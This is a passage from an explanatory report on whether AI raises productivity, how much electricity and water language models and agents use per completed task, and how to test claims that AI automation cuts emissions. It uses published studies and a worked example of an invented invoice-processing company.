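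Growth of 2.1% is faster than the 2010s average of about 1.5% a year (Syverson, 2026, *Understanding AI and Productivity*), but still well below that of the 1995 to 2004 boom, when growth was roughly twice as fast as in the 2010s. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reports that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, calculated in July that growth had averaged 2.1% since the end of 2019. The latest year is therefore typical of a period that began three years before ChatGPT, which makes it hard to attribute the improvement to AI.

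The pandemic also distorted the figures. When restaurants close and software companies stay open, average output per hour rises even though nobody works faster. Syverson thinks shifts like this caused most of the large rise and fall in productivity during those years. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They find that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, but they expect it to become large and lasting.

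Others already see a bigger effect. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 because companies had begun to benefit from their earlier investments. It also cites Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who concludes that AI is making a large contribution because the information and communications sector increased its output in the third quarter of 2025 while cutting jobs. But the sector also sells computing to everyone else, so the AI boom raises demand for its products whether or not its own staff use AI well. The later national figures don't show continued acceleration either.

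Total factor productivity gives less support for optimism. Fortune (2026) reports that it has struggled to grow since a surge after the pandemic, even as labour productivity has made solid gains. This may be because American companies have bought a lot of new equipment. Fortune notes a similar divergence during the computer boom of the 1990s, so the current one doesn't rule out later gains. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for hours or for how intensively companies use the workers and machines they already have, since a half-empty warehouse that gets busier will ship more per hour without any new technology.

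Furman (2026) takes a position between these views in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*. He sees the beginning of a small increase in productivity from AI but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July, he estimated that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. US labour productivity rose by about 14% over the same period, so AI would account for roughly a thirtieth of the increase. He is fairly optimistic and expects future productivity growth of around 2.5% a year, though not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

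Furman also estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Both figures reflect spending, which adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses the data centres, so neither is evidence that AI makes office work more productive.

The national data can test company claims only when the claimed gains are large. The four-country survey implies a gain of 0.1 percentage points a year, which would be impossible to see in figures that moved by 2.2 points from one quarter to the next. The forecasts of the US finance executives are easier to check. Weighted to match the economy, their forecasts were for AI to add 1.9% to revenue per worker in 2026. If that had happened by the third quarter, everything else would have added only about 0.2% to national productivity growth.

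More likely, the executives were too optimistic or some of the revenue came from competitors. When a shop's new chatbot wins customers from another shop, the first shop reports a gain from AI, but the second is unlikely to report its lost sales as an effect of its own AI. Adding up such answers therefore overstates the national gain.

### Why aren't the gains larger?

It may be too early for large gains to appear in company results or national statistics. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and US employees for 1.8 hours. If each hour of use saves half an hour of work, a US employee saves 0.9 hours in a 40-hour week, or a little over 2%. If a fifth of that saving reaches finished output, roughly the share in one study of software developers, output rises by about 0.5%. This estimate leaves out agents that work in the background, but it shows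 that AI can save a lot of time on single tasks while national gains remain tiny.

Companies' own descriptions fit this explanation. In the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, most businesses in the bank's part of the Midwest and South were at an early stage: 34% said a small share of employees used AI regularly, and 25% were still testing it. Use is growing quickly. The share of British companies with any AI rose from 61% to 71% in less than a year. Some companies may also be in the dip of the productivity J-curve.

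The statistics may also miss part of the benefit. If a model helps a support worker explain a refund more clearly, the customer is happier, but nobody pays more and GDP stays the same. Saved labour is harder to miss, because a company that produced the same output in fewer hours would show higher productivity even if the statistics ignored quality. More than 90% of executives in the four-country survey reported no effect on employment.

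Bottlenecks would produce the same pattern of faster work and unchanged output, and there is direct evidence of them in software companies. National figures look the same whether clerks save time that their company doesn't use or save no time at all. Only the company's own records of hours, queues and finished cases can distinguish the two.

Job cuts may also cancel some gains. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma describes research on millions of employee reviews, in which companies whose workers felt more negative about AI tended to be less productive. Ma argues that layoffs in the name of AI damage the goodwill that companies need to use it well. Low productivity may also cause the negative feelings, since workers at a struggling company have more reason to fear losing their jobs to AI.

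Finally, the average gain may be small because few companies have a large one. Furman divides companies into three groups: some that have become less productive while their staff work out how to use AI, a majority that hardly use it, and perhaps 10% that have gained a lot. If 10% of companies gained 10%, another 10% lost 3% and the rest saw no change, the average would be 0.7%. A company could learn little from that average about what it could achieve itself.

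These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If it is only too early for gains to show, they should grow as companies use AI more. If bottlenecks are the main cause, gains should grow mostly at companies that also change their processes. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year. If use keeps rising and close to 89% of executives still report no effect in 2028, it will be hard to argue that companies only need more time.

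## Measuring the electricity used per completed case

The hypothetical company pays for its model by the token, so its accounts don't record the electricity the model uses. The provider pays for that electricity and seldom publishes how much is used. The company can still estimate it from published figures, but it has to know which equipment each figure covers, what kind of task was measured, and how often the model gets that task right.

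### Where the electricity goes

Language models run on *accelerators*, chips that do many simple calculations at once. For each request, the accelerators first process the input tokens, largely in parallel, and then produce the output tokens one at a time, which takes more energy per token. The accelerators depend on a *host*, an ordinary computer whose processors and memory supply them with work. Providers keep some machines idle in case demand surges or other machines fail, and these still draw power. The building also uses electricity for cooling and for converting power from the grid.

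A server works on many customers' requests at once, so a provider can't meter a single request, but it can meter all the machines for a day and divide the total by the number of requests. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, did this for text prompts to Google's assistant, Gemini, in May 2025.

| Equipment | Watt-hours per median prompt |
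|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

The machines used 0.22 Wh, and the researchers added 9% for overhead, which brought the total to 0.24 Wh. They based the 9% on Google's average *power usage effectiveness* of 1.09. This ratio is all the electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity its computers use. A 10-watt lamp uses 0.24 Wh in about a minute and a half.

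Google also calculated a narrower figure, to match the way earlier studies had measured. Counting only the accelerators lowers the figure from 0.24 to 0.14 Wh, and counting only those in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres lowers it to 0.10 Wh. Someone who compared Google's 0.24 Wh with another company's 0.10 Wh could conclude that one model was more than twice as efficient, even if both used the same amount of electricity.

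Even the wider boundary leaves out the user's device, data storage, the training of the model and the networks that carry a prompt to Google. *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for Epoch AI (Ostrovsky, 2026), gives about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. The two figures describe different services, so development may not account for the whole difference.

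A company that runs a model on its own machines can measure the electricity directly, but it also has to choose what to count. When Panigrahy and colleagues metered only the agent's own program, they captured just 4.7% to 6.1% of the energy, because the model ran in a separate program on the graphics chip. Counting the clean-up after each task, such as writing logs, added 36.4% to the energy of a single model call but only 2.8% to that of an agent. Including clean-up therefore makes an agent's energy use look lower relative to that of a single call.

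### From a short answer to an agent

Estimates of the electricity used for a short chatbot answer range from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a factor of about 100. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates from 13 sources, attributes most such disagreement to differences in what researchers counted and what task they assumed. The lowest estimate is for a small open model, and the highest, from 2023, is based on early guesses about ChatGPT.

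To make the estimates comparable, Bahi converts them all to the same boundary, which includes accelerators, hosts and overhead but not idle machines or hardware manufacturing. For example, Bahi multiplies an estimate that covers only accelerators by 1.72, the ratio of total to accelerator energy in Google's measurement. The reference value for each task is the median of the estimates that best fit the task.

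| Task | Reference value (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Estimates behind the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 7 |
| Question about a long document (about 10,000 input tokens) | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 3 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 10 |
| Task delegated to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 |

A reasoning model uses more energy because it generates a long hidden text, one token at a time, before it answers. A long document uses more energy mainly because the model has to process more input.

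The value for short answers is reasonably well supported. Five estimates for the standard version of ChatGPT or Gemini, or for a similar large service, fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. They include Google's measurement, a figure that OpenAI's chief executive gave without explanation, and three modelled estimates from separate groups. One of the database's sources, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2026), put the median at 0.31 Wh and found that prominent estimates based on unrealistic operating conditions were 4 to 20 times too high. For example, a laboratory test may run one request at a time on a machine that would serve many customers at once in a data centre.

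Nine of the ten estimates behind the reasoning value come from the same modelling study, so the value is less reliable than if all ten were independent. All the values may soon be out of date. Google reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly because of better models.

### One user's records

The 150 Wh for an agent comes from a single heavy user. In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, Zeke Hausfather, who works for the payments company Stripe, analysed eight weeks of his own use of Claude Code. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens, or about 12 calls and nearly 3 million tokens per prompt. He estimated the total at 170 kilowatt-hours (kWh), or 170,000 Wh.

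The token counts are exact, because the software records them, but converting them to electricity takes guesswork. About 96% of the tokens were text from earlier in the session that the agent reread from the provider's cache. Rereading cached text takes less energy than processing new text, but no provider publishes how much less. Hausfather assumed it takes 10% as much, because Anthropic charges 10% of the normal price for cached text. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so they are a doubtful guide to energy use. Hausfather also tried 1% and 25% as limits, and the choice of percentage accounts for most of the range from 60 to 290 Wh.

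Couch (2026) made a similar estimate from another set of Claude Code records in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*. According to The Climate Brink, Couch's median session used about 41 Wh, compared with about 600 Wh for Hausfather's. The two are much closer per token, at about 69 Wh per million for Couch's session of 592,000 tokens and about 60 Wh per million for Hausfather's session of around ten million. Most of the difference between the sessions therefore comes from how much work each person gave the agent. The agreement per token is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because both men relied on published assumptions and could not measure the provider's machines.

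The 150 Wh is also an average per typed prompt, although the database lists it as the energy of a delegated task. If an agent needs four prompts to finish a job, the job uses 600 Wh. Hausfather's records don't show how many jobs ended in a correct result.

### Why typical figures understate an organisation's use

An organisation might estimate its electricity use by multiplying a published figure for a typical prompt by the number of prompts its staff type. In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) calculated how large the error could be for an Australian university with 20,000 students.

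Their model simulates requests of six kinds, from general chat to difficult problem-solving, on four plausible designs of a large language model. At the median, a request uses 0.297 Wh, close to the companies' own figures. The university's users send about 17.2 million messages a year, so the simple calculation gives 5.1 megawatt-hours (MWh), or 5,100 kWh. The full model gives 17.3 MWh, which is 3.4 times as much. The difference has three parts:

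| Reason for the shortfall | Factor |
|---|---|
| The mean request uses 0.797 Wh, more than the median of 0.297 Wh | 2.68 |
| Each message leads to an average of 1.13 model calls | 1.13 |
| The university's calls are more demanding than the mean request | 1.12 |
| Combined | 3.4 |

The first factor matters most because the size of the largest requests affects the total electricity use but not the median. In the model, the most demanding 10% of requests use about 58% of the electricity.

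The same could happen with invoices. Suppose 9,000 invoices a month are one page long and use 1 Wh each, while the other 1,000 have long attachments and use 20 Wh each. The median is 1 Wh, so multiplying it by 10,000 gives 10 kWh. The actual total is 29 kWh, and the long invoices use 20 kWh of that.

Google's 0.24 Wh is an unusual median. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. They chose this measure because a few extreme prompts can distort a mean. This is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but it makes the figure unsuitable for calculating a total, because the figure wouldn't change even if prompts to the models that use the most energy needed ten times as much.

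Garland and Heneghan also modelled a 2030 scenario in which agents do much more of the university's work. In it, each message leads to 2.17 model calls, many with long inputs, and the simple calculation is too low by a factor of about 15. The scenario is meant for planning and assumes present efficiency, but more efficient hardware and models could offset much of the growth.

The 3.4 is also uncertain. The researchers had to assume the university's mix of tasks, and their range for the annual total is 3.1 to 47.1 MWh. Two checks support their model. It predicted processing speeds to within a factor of two in 12 of 13 hardware tests that they hadn't used to build it, and its median agrees with the figures that Google and others have published. But those figures describe typical or average prompts, so they are weak evidence about the few demanding requests that use most of the electricity.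 The direction of the error is much more certain than its size, because a few demanding requests will raise the mean above the median and extra model calls can only add electricity.

### Counting failures

An average per request, even a correct one, still doesn't show how much electricity it takes to get a usable result. Panigrahy and colleagues therefore propose *energy per successful goal*, a goal being whatever the user asked for. For a business process, this is the energy per successful case:

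energy per successful case = energy of all attempts at all cases ÷ cases finished correctly

The electricity used per completed case can be calculated in the same way as the cost of pass, by dividing the average energy used per submitted case by the share of cases that succeed.

The paper follows one reasoning task in which an agent failed twice and finished on its third attempt. The attempts used 160, 167 and 159 joules, or 487 joules (about 0.14 watt-hours) in total after rounding. Measuring only the last attempt would give 159 joules, about a third of the total, and averaging over the 21 model calls in all three attempts would give about 23 joules per call.

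To measure how much energy retries use, the researchers deliberately made some attempts fail. On reasoning tasks, each failure added about as much energy as a task that succeeded the first time. The energy per call changed by less than 15%, so a company that tracked only this figure would hardly notice that its agent was attempting each task two or three times.

Counting failures can change which model looks best on energy use, as it can on cost. Panigrahy and colleagues ranked small models by energy in 14 comparisons. In six of them, the model that used the least energy per submitted task did not use the least per successful task.

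### When an agent uses less energy than a single call

An agent normally makes several calls where a simpler system makes one, but it might still use less energy per success if it succeeds more often. Let *R* be the agent's energy per submitted case divided by that of a single call. The agent uses less energy per successful case only if:

agent's success rate > R × single call's success rate

Because no success rate can exceed 100%, the agent can use less electricity per completed case only if the single call succeeds on fewer than 1/*R* of the cases. If the agent uses ten times the energy on each case, the single call has to fail on more than 90% of them.

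Panigrahy and colleagues compared agents with single calls on 23 kinds of task. The agent's energy per success ranged from 0.04 to 51 times that of the single call. The agent used more energy per success in 41 of the 45 comparisons, because the single call usually succeeded too often for any gain in success rate to offset the agent's extra energy use.

On one school-level maths problem, the single call generated 130 tokens and used 142 joules. The agent wrote a plan, solved the problem twice and then wrote a final answer, using 778 tokens and 853 joules. Both answers were correct. Across 50 such problems, the single call got 48 right and the agent got 45, even though the agent used a calculator every time.

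The four comparisons that favoured the agent all involved an exact calculation that the models could rarely do in text. With one model, the single call got 3 of 30 right. The agent passed the sum to a calculator and used about a third as much energy per task, because it didn't have to write out the working. This is a good reason for the invented company to use ordinary software to add up invoice lines.

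Software development tasks show a similar pattern. In *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, Astekin, Tun and colleagues (2026) tested systems ranging from a single query to a team of agents on five kinds of task, including writing code and finding security flaws. The teams used 6.36 times as much energy on average. A single query was the most accurate approach on average for four of the five tasks, and the teams were best only at finding security flaws.

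Both experiments used open models on the researchers' own machines, so their joule figures don't apply to a large commercial service. The agents in the first experiment also never checked whether their answers were right. An agent that tested its own code and fixed the faults might succeed often enough to justify the extra energy. A single model call can't complete some cases, such as those that require looking up a supplier's record and then changing it. For these, the useful comparison is between different agents.

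### The electricity behind 10,000 invoices

The invented company's model reads each invoice together with the order, the receipt and some instructions, so the reference value for a long document, 2.9 Wh, is a reasonable first estimate of the electricity used per invoice. At that rate, processing 10,000 invoices a month would take 29 kWh, compared with 1,500 kWh if an agent handled each one at 150 Wh.

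The model both reads and matches 9,025 of the 10,000 invoices correctly, or 90.25%. Dividing the electricity used per invoice by that share gives 3.2 Wh per successful invoice for the single call, and 166 Wh for the agent if it had the same success rate. Clerks redo the other 975 invoices by hand, so the company still finishes all 10,000, but electricity per successful invoice is the fairer measure for comparing models.

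Neither estimate was made for this process. The cost calculation was based on 15,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per invoice, which allows a rough check. Bahi reports Couch's estimates as 390 Wh per million new input tokens, 39 Wh per million cached tokens and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. At these rates, the single call uses 5.85 Wh for input and 3.9 Wh for output. The total of 9.75 Wh is more than three times the reference value.

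The same method gives a lower figure for the agent if it starts with the same 15,000 tokens, takes 20 steps, adds 1,000 tokens to its history at each step after the first, and writes 300 tokens per step.

| Type of token | Tokens per invoice | Electricity (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 34,000 | 13.3 |
| Cached input | 456,000 | 17.8 |
| Output | 6,000 | 11.7 |
| Total | 496,000 | 42.7 |

That is less than a third of 150 Wh, which is plausible because Hausfather's agent processed about six times as many tokens per prompt. A short, well-defined invoice task probably needs less electricity than a typical programming task, so 1,500 kWh is likely a high estimate.

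The possible results cover a wide range:

| Method and source of the estimate | Wh per invoice | kWh per month | Wh per successful invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, Garland and Heneghan's mean for a long document | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.35 |
| Single call, Bahi's reference value | 2.9 | 29 | 3.2 |
| Single call, Couch's figures per token | 9.75 | 98 | 10.8 |
| 20-step agent, Couch's figures per token | 42.7 | 427 | 47 |
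| Agent, Bahi's reference value | 150 | 1,500 | 166 |

The estimates for a single call differ by a factor of 30, perhaps partly because Garland and Heneghan had shorter documents in mind. They also assumed efficient machines that serve many requests at once. The company can't resolve the difference without data from its provider.

Electricity per completed case can still be used to choose between the two methods. With Bahi's values, the agent uses 52 times as much energy as the single call, so it could use less per completed invoice only if the single call succeeded on fewer than 2% of invoices. With Couch's figures, the agent uses 4.4 times as much, and the threshold rises to 23%. The single call's actual success rate is 90.25%, far above both thresholds.

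The company could also use the agent only for invoices that the single call gets wrong. A clerk's check finds these 975 invoices, and the agent uses 146 kWh on them, for a monthly total of 175 kWh. If the agent gets 80% of them right, each of the 780 extra successes takes about 188 Wh, nearly 60 times as much as a success with the single call. The clerks save about 75 hours, even with the time for a second check deducted, so the company may well decide that the extra electricity is worth it.

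The calculation should also include the clerks' own computers. With a single check, clerks spend about 280 hours a month checking and correcting. At 50 watts, Hausfather's figure for his laptop, their computers use 14 kWh a month, about half as much as the model does under the 29 kWh estimate. For an agent that uses 1,500 kWh, they add only about 1%.

### Carbon emissions

The emissions depend on how the power stations supplying the data centre generate electricity. The usual unit is a kilogram of *carbon dioxide equivalent* (CO₂e), which converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect:

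emissions = electricity used × emissions per kWh

Garland and Heneghan list averages of 0.041 kg per kWh for France, which relies heavily on nuclear power, and 0.384 kg for the United States.

| Method | Electricity per month | Emissions in France | Emissions in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 29 kWh | 1.2 kg | 11 kg |
| Agent | 1,500 kWh | 62 kg | 576 kg |

Moving the work from an average American data centre to a French one cuts emissions by almost 90%, but the agent in France still emits more than five times as much as the single call in America. Over a year in the American data centre, the single call emits about 134 kg and the agent about 6.9 tonnes. A typical American petrol car emits about 4.6 tonnes a year, based on The Climate Brink's figures. The agent therefore emits about as much as one and a half cars, and the single call about 3% as much as one car.

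The company may not know which average to use, because providers don't always disclose where they process a request. Emissions from the same electricity can also be counted in two ways. *Location-based* accounting uses the average emissions of the local grid, while *market-based* accounting also credits the provider for the clean energy it buys. For 2024, the figure for Google's data centres is 345 grams per kWh with location-based accounting and 94 grams with market-based accounting.

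Google's published emissions figure of 0.03 grams for a median prompt is market-based. The location-based figure would be about 0.09 grams. Both can be correct, but a company comparing two providers should use the same method for each. Buying clean energy doesn't necessarily mean that clean power was available when and where the model ran.

### Water and hardware

Many data centres evaporate water to remove heat. Google's data centres use an average of 1.15 litres for each kWh that their computers draw, which gives 0.26 millilitres for a median prompt. At the same rate, processing the month's invoices would use about 31 litres with the single call and about 1,600 with the agent. A litre matters more in a dry region, so a global average is a poor guide to local harm.

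Water figures depend even more on the boundary than electricity figures do. The French company Mistral reported 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer, about 170 times Google's figure. Mistral's figure comes from a *life-cycle analysis*, which tries to cover a product from manufacture to disposal. Google's covers only cooling water at its own sites, which leaves out the water used by power stations and chip factories. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026) reviewed 75 studies in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* and concluded that researchers and companies systematically underreport this indirect use, along with the emissions from making hardware.

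Google estimates that about 0.010 of the 0.033 grams emitted for a median prompt comes from manufacturing the machines and from the company's direct emissions, such as burning fuel on site. That is about 0.042 kg per kWh. If the invented company's provider used similar machines, this would raise the American emissions by roughly a tenth and double the French ones. On a clean grid, keeping hardware busy and using it for longer can therefore matter as much as saving electricity.

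### What to ask the provider

Some providers already give customers partial figures. Garland and Heneghan note that Google Cloud's carbon reports cover programs that use Gemini through its cloud services, but the reports follow the customer's billing categories and don't give energy per request. Microsoft's emissions dashboard for its office software didn't include Copilot when they wrote.

The invented company should ask the provider for the mean energy per call on work like its own, and what equipment the figure covers. A median for all customers would be much less useful, since most of them aren't processing invoices. If the provider won't supply a mean, the company can ask for energy per million tokens, with separate values for new input, cached input and output.

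The company can collect the remaining data itself. If it already records the model's version and whether each result was correct, it only needs to start logging every call and retry, with the number of tokens of each type. Once a provider publishes better energy figures, the company could use these records to calculate the energy used per successful invoice, including for earlier months.

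## Testing claims that automation saves energy and emissions

The invented company's model uses about 29 kWh a month to read and match 10,000 invoices. Total electricity use could still fall if the clerks then used their computers less. Technology companies and public agencies make similar claims about whole industries, where the possible savings are far larger. Testing such a claim requires an estimate of what would have happened without the technology, and evidence that the energy use it was supposed to reduce fell.

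### How to calculate avoided emissions

*Avoided emissions* are emissions that a technology supposedly prevents elsewhere:

avoided emissions = baseline emissions − emissions of the new process − the technology's own footprint

Suppose a delivery company's vans would have emitted 100 tonnes of CO₂e next year. Route-planning software cuts this to 94 tonnes, and making and running the computers it uses emits 1 tonne, so the company avoids 5 tonnes. But rising fuel prices might have led the drivers to choose shorter routes anyway. If the vans would have emitted only 96 tonnes without the software, the company avoids 1 tonne. A 4% change in the baseline removes 80% of the saving, because the saving is a small difference between two large numbers.

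The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, published a standard for such calculations, ITU-T L.1480, in 2022. It requires users to define the technology, the activity it affects and the baseline. They must then count the technology's own emissions from manufacture to disposal, along with any increases or decreases it causes in the activity. They must also look for wider effects, such as people driving more because driving has become cheaper.

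The standard covers information technology in general, and the assessor must construct the baseline, so two careful assessors can reach different results. The 2026 review *The environmental impact of ICT* still finds no standardised method for assessing AI. *The Future of Generative AI in Software Engineering* (Gröpler, Klepke and colleagues, 2025) lists a reliable model of the full carbon footprint of AI-assisted software development as an unsolved problem.

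### Which technology does the saving?

Claims about AI often combine very different technologies. Most of the possible savings at the invented company don't depend on a generative model:

| Possible saving | Example | What would do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Less computer and office time | Clerks spend 5.3 fewer minutes on each invoice | A generative model |
| Less paper and travel | Suppliers send data files instead of printed invoices | Ordinary software |
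| Fewer errors and returns | Buyers order from agreed price lists | A new rule, perhaps with a model to check unclear orders |
| Better logistics | Lorries leave fuller and take shorter routes | Optimisation software |
| Better building control | Heating depends on how many people are in the office | Sensors and a predictive model |

Avoiding the transport of goods can save much more than reducing office work. If a van emits 0.25 kg per kilometre, a 20-kilometre trip to return the wrong goods emits 5 kg. The invoice model, running on electricity with average American emissions, emits about that much processing 4,500 invoices, so it would offset its own emissions if it prevented one such trip in every 4,500 invoices.

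But the invoice usually arrives after the goods, so reading it faster can't prevent the delivery trip. Better ordering could prevent it, and that doesn't need AI. The model might slow the move away from paper, since a company that can cheaply read scanned letters has less reason to ask its suppliers for data files.

### Forecasts for the whole world

A much-quoted estimate in the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *AI and climate change* is that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. That is about 5% of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025), and four times what the IEA expects all data centres to emit in its main scenario.

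The IEA's examples have little to do with office work. They include finding methane leaks with satellites, running gas power plants closer to their best operating conditions, and improving the fuel mix in cement kilns. Better driving and route choices can make vehicles 5% to 10% more efficient, and better control of heating and cooling can cut their energy use by around 10%. None of these applications needs a language model, so the 1,400 million tonnes figure can't support a claim that automating invoices or customer service cuts emissions.

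The figure also depends on wide adoption. The IEA warns that there is "currently no momentum" that would ensure this, and that the effect could still be marginal in 2035. Passengers who switch from trains to self-driving cars could also cancel some of the savings. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports a newer IEA estimate that savings could exceed 13 exajoules by 2035, or about 3% of the world's final energy consumption, again if deployment scales up.

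Stern and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Green and intelligent* that AI could cut emissions by much more, 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO₂e a year by 2035 in power, food and road transport alone. Part of that reduction assumes that AI would help people switch sooner to products such as meat substitutes and shared electric cars, so the estimate depends on what people choose to eat and drive a decade from now. Those choices are much harder to predict than the efficiency of a cement kiln.

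AI might also raise emissions by making the economy grow faster, so neither estimate shows whether it will lower total emissions. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) includes this effect in a model of the economy and the climate. In one of its scenarios, AI raises annual emissions in 2100 from 61.8 to 76.2 billion tonnes, or 23%, even after subtracting the direct savings from AI applications. That scenario assumes weak climate policy, with an average carbon price that rises from $6 a tonne in 2020 to about $43 in 2100. A higher price would presumably reduce the increase.

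The IEA expects less harm from growth. Its modelling in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) indicates that if AI raised GDP, energy demand would rise proportionally less than GDP, and that energy policy and technology would matter more. The two analyses look at different dates, 2035 and 2100, so they don't directly contradict each other. Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025), in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, describe AI's long-term effect on emissions as contested, which seems fair. Forecasts of a net benefit usually assume supportive climate policies and targeted investment as well as AI.

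### What company claims rest on

In February 2026, the analyst Ketan Joshi published an audit of 154 statements that AI will benefit the climate. According to the Green Web Foundation, the statements came from eight of the most commonly cited sources. Climate Action Against Disinformation's *Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax* reports that 26% of them cited published academic papers and 36% cited no evidence. The other 38% relied on weaker sources, such as company websites.

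Most of the claimed benefits came from what AlgorithmWatch calls "traditional" AI, which uses much less energy than consumer chatbots. Joshi found no example of ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot producing a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. This is the most relevant result for office automation, although the audit covered only prominent claims and could have missed a small company with good measurements.

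The publishers' headline that 74% of the claims are unproven overstates the audit's finding, which is that 74% didn't cite academic papers. A factory's meter readings could prove a saving without an academic paper, and a paper may contain only a forecast. The publishers are also advocacy groups with a position on the issue. But a company that had measured a saving would have good reason to publish the measurement, so the lack of evidence is still a reason to doubt the claims.

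One claim in the audit credited an AI tool with other people's savings. Global Warming is Real's *How Big Tech Greenwashes AI’s Climate Benefits* (2026) describes how Google linked its Solar API, which helps map possible solar production, to an emissions reduction of six million tonnes. That figure is the estimated total saving from the solar installations. The tool's contribution would be the difference in savings with and without it. If it had led to 5% more solar power, for example, its contribution would be about 0.3 million tonnes.

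Claims like this also lead to double counting. The panel manufacturer, the installer, the owner and the software company could each report the same six million tonnes, for a total of 24 million on paper. The claims therefore cannot be added together, even if each one seems reasonable to the company making it.

Repetition can also make a forecast look like an established result. One common claim is that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030. Particle.news' *New Report Calls Big Tech’s AI Climate Claims Greenwashing* traces it to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG and a report commissioned by Google, which relied on consultants' experience. Consultants may know what worked for their clients, but those clients chose to buy the technology, probably because it suited them. Applying their savings to the whole world assumes it would suit everyone else equally well.

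Baselines can be unrealistic too. Suppose a company uses AI translation in 100 video meetings with foreign suppliers and counts 100 avoided flights. If its buyers would otherwise have flown to only two of those meetings and held the rest in poor English by video, the company has claimed 50 times the number of flights it avoided.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that a useful application in one sector does not earn environmental credit for AI infrastructure as a whole. A software company that does cut heating in its customers' buildings can't subtract that saving from the emissions of an unrelated chatbot and call the chatbot clean. If it reports both figures, it should report them separately.

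### Does a model use less energy than a person?

Some researchers have compared a model's emissions with those of a person doing the same work. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) started a dispute over this comparison when they concluded, in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less CO₂e than a human per page of text. They estimated that a ChatGPT query emitted 2.2 grams, including a share of the emissions from training the model. To estimate a human's hourly emissions, they divided an American's total emissions of about 15 tonnes a year by the number of hours in a year. By this method, a writer who spends 0.8 hours on a 250-word page emits about 1,400 grams.

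Those 1,400 grams include the writer's share of emissions from holidays, home heating and everything else. Tomlinson and colleagues also calculated that running a 75-watt laptop for the same 0.8 hours emits 27 grams. If only the laptop is counted, the writer still emits more than the query, but about 12 times as much rather than 1,500 times.

Stefan Pauliuk set out the main objections to a study comparing AI with human writers in the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression*. Pauliuk expected AI to use less energy per page, but argued that a fair comparison would include a writer's office space and exclude the writer's holidays. It would also account for people asking a model for several drafts and using only one, because the human writing speed already includes corrections.

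Whether automation appears to save energy and emissions also depends on the baseline. Tomlinson told UC Irvine (2023) that AI is "a train wreck" for the environment compared with a word processor, but not compared with a human collaborator. Both comparisons can apply in the same office. A clerk might use a model to check the spelling of an e-mail, which replaces a spell checker that needs almost no electricity, or to write a first draft, which saves some working time.

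In a follow-up, *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) made more cautious assumptions. They estimated that the model Llama-3-70B used about 20 Wh to write a 500-word page, which they assumed takes a person 1.67 hours. For the person, they counted only a share of home electricity, which came to 850 Wh for an American and 66 Wh for an Indian, or 44 and 3.4 times the model's use.

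They also defended counting more than the task itself, arguing that an employer is "effectively renting a portion of that person’s life" and pays a salary that supports the whole of it. This is a coherent way to divide responsibility for existing emissions between employers, but it doesn't show how emissions would change if a model did the work. The writer would still live in the same home and run the same refrigerator. Ren and colleagues left out the writer's computer to avoid counting its electricity twice, yet its electricity use is the most likely to fall when a model does the writing.

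*More than MACs* (2025) instead counts only the brain's energy use, which it divides by the speed of speech to get about 6 joules per word. Well-optimised language models used less. But people write far more slowly than they speak. At 300 words an hour, a 20-watt brain uses 240 joules per word, 40 times as much. The brain also uses about the same amount of energy when the person isn't writing, so handing the work to a model wouldn't save that energy.

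The next table compares these ways of counting for the same 500-word page. The model's 20 Wh is the same in every row.

| What counts as the person's energy | Wh per page | Compared with the model |
|---|---|---|
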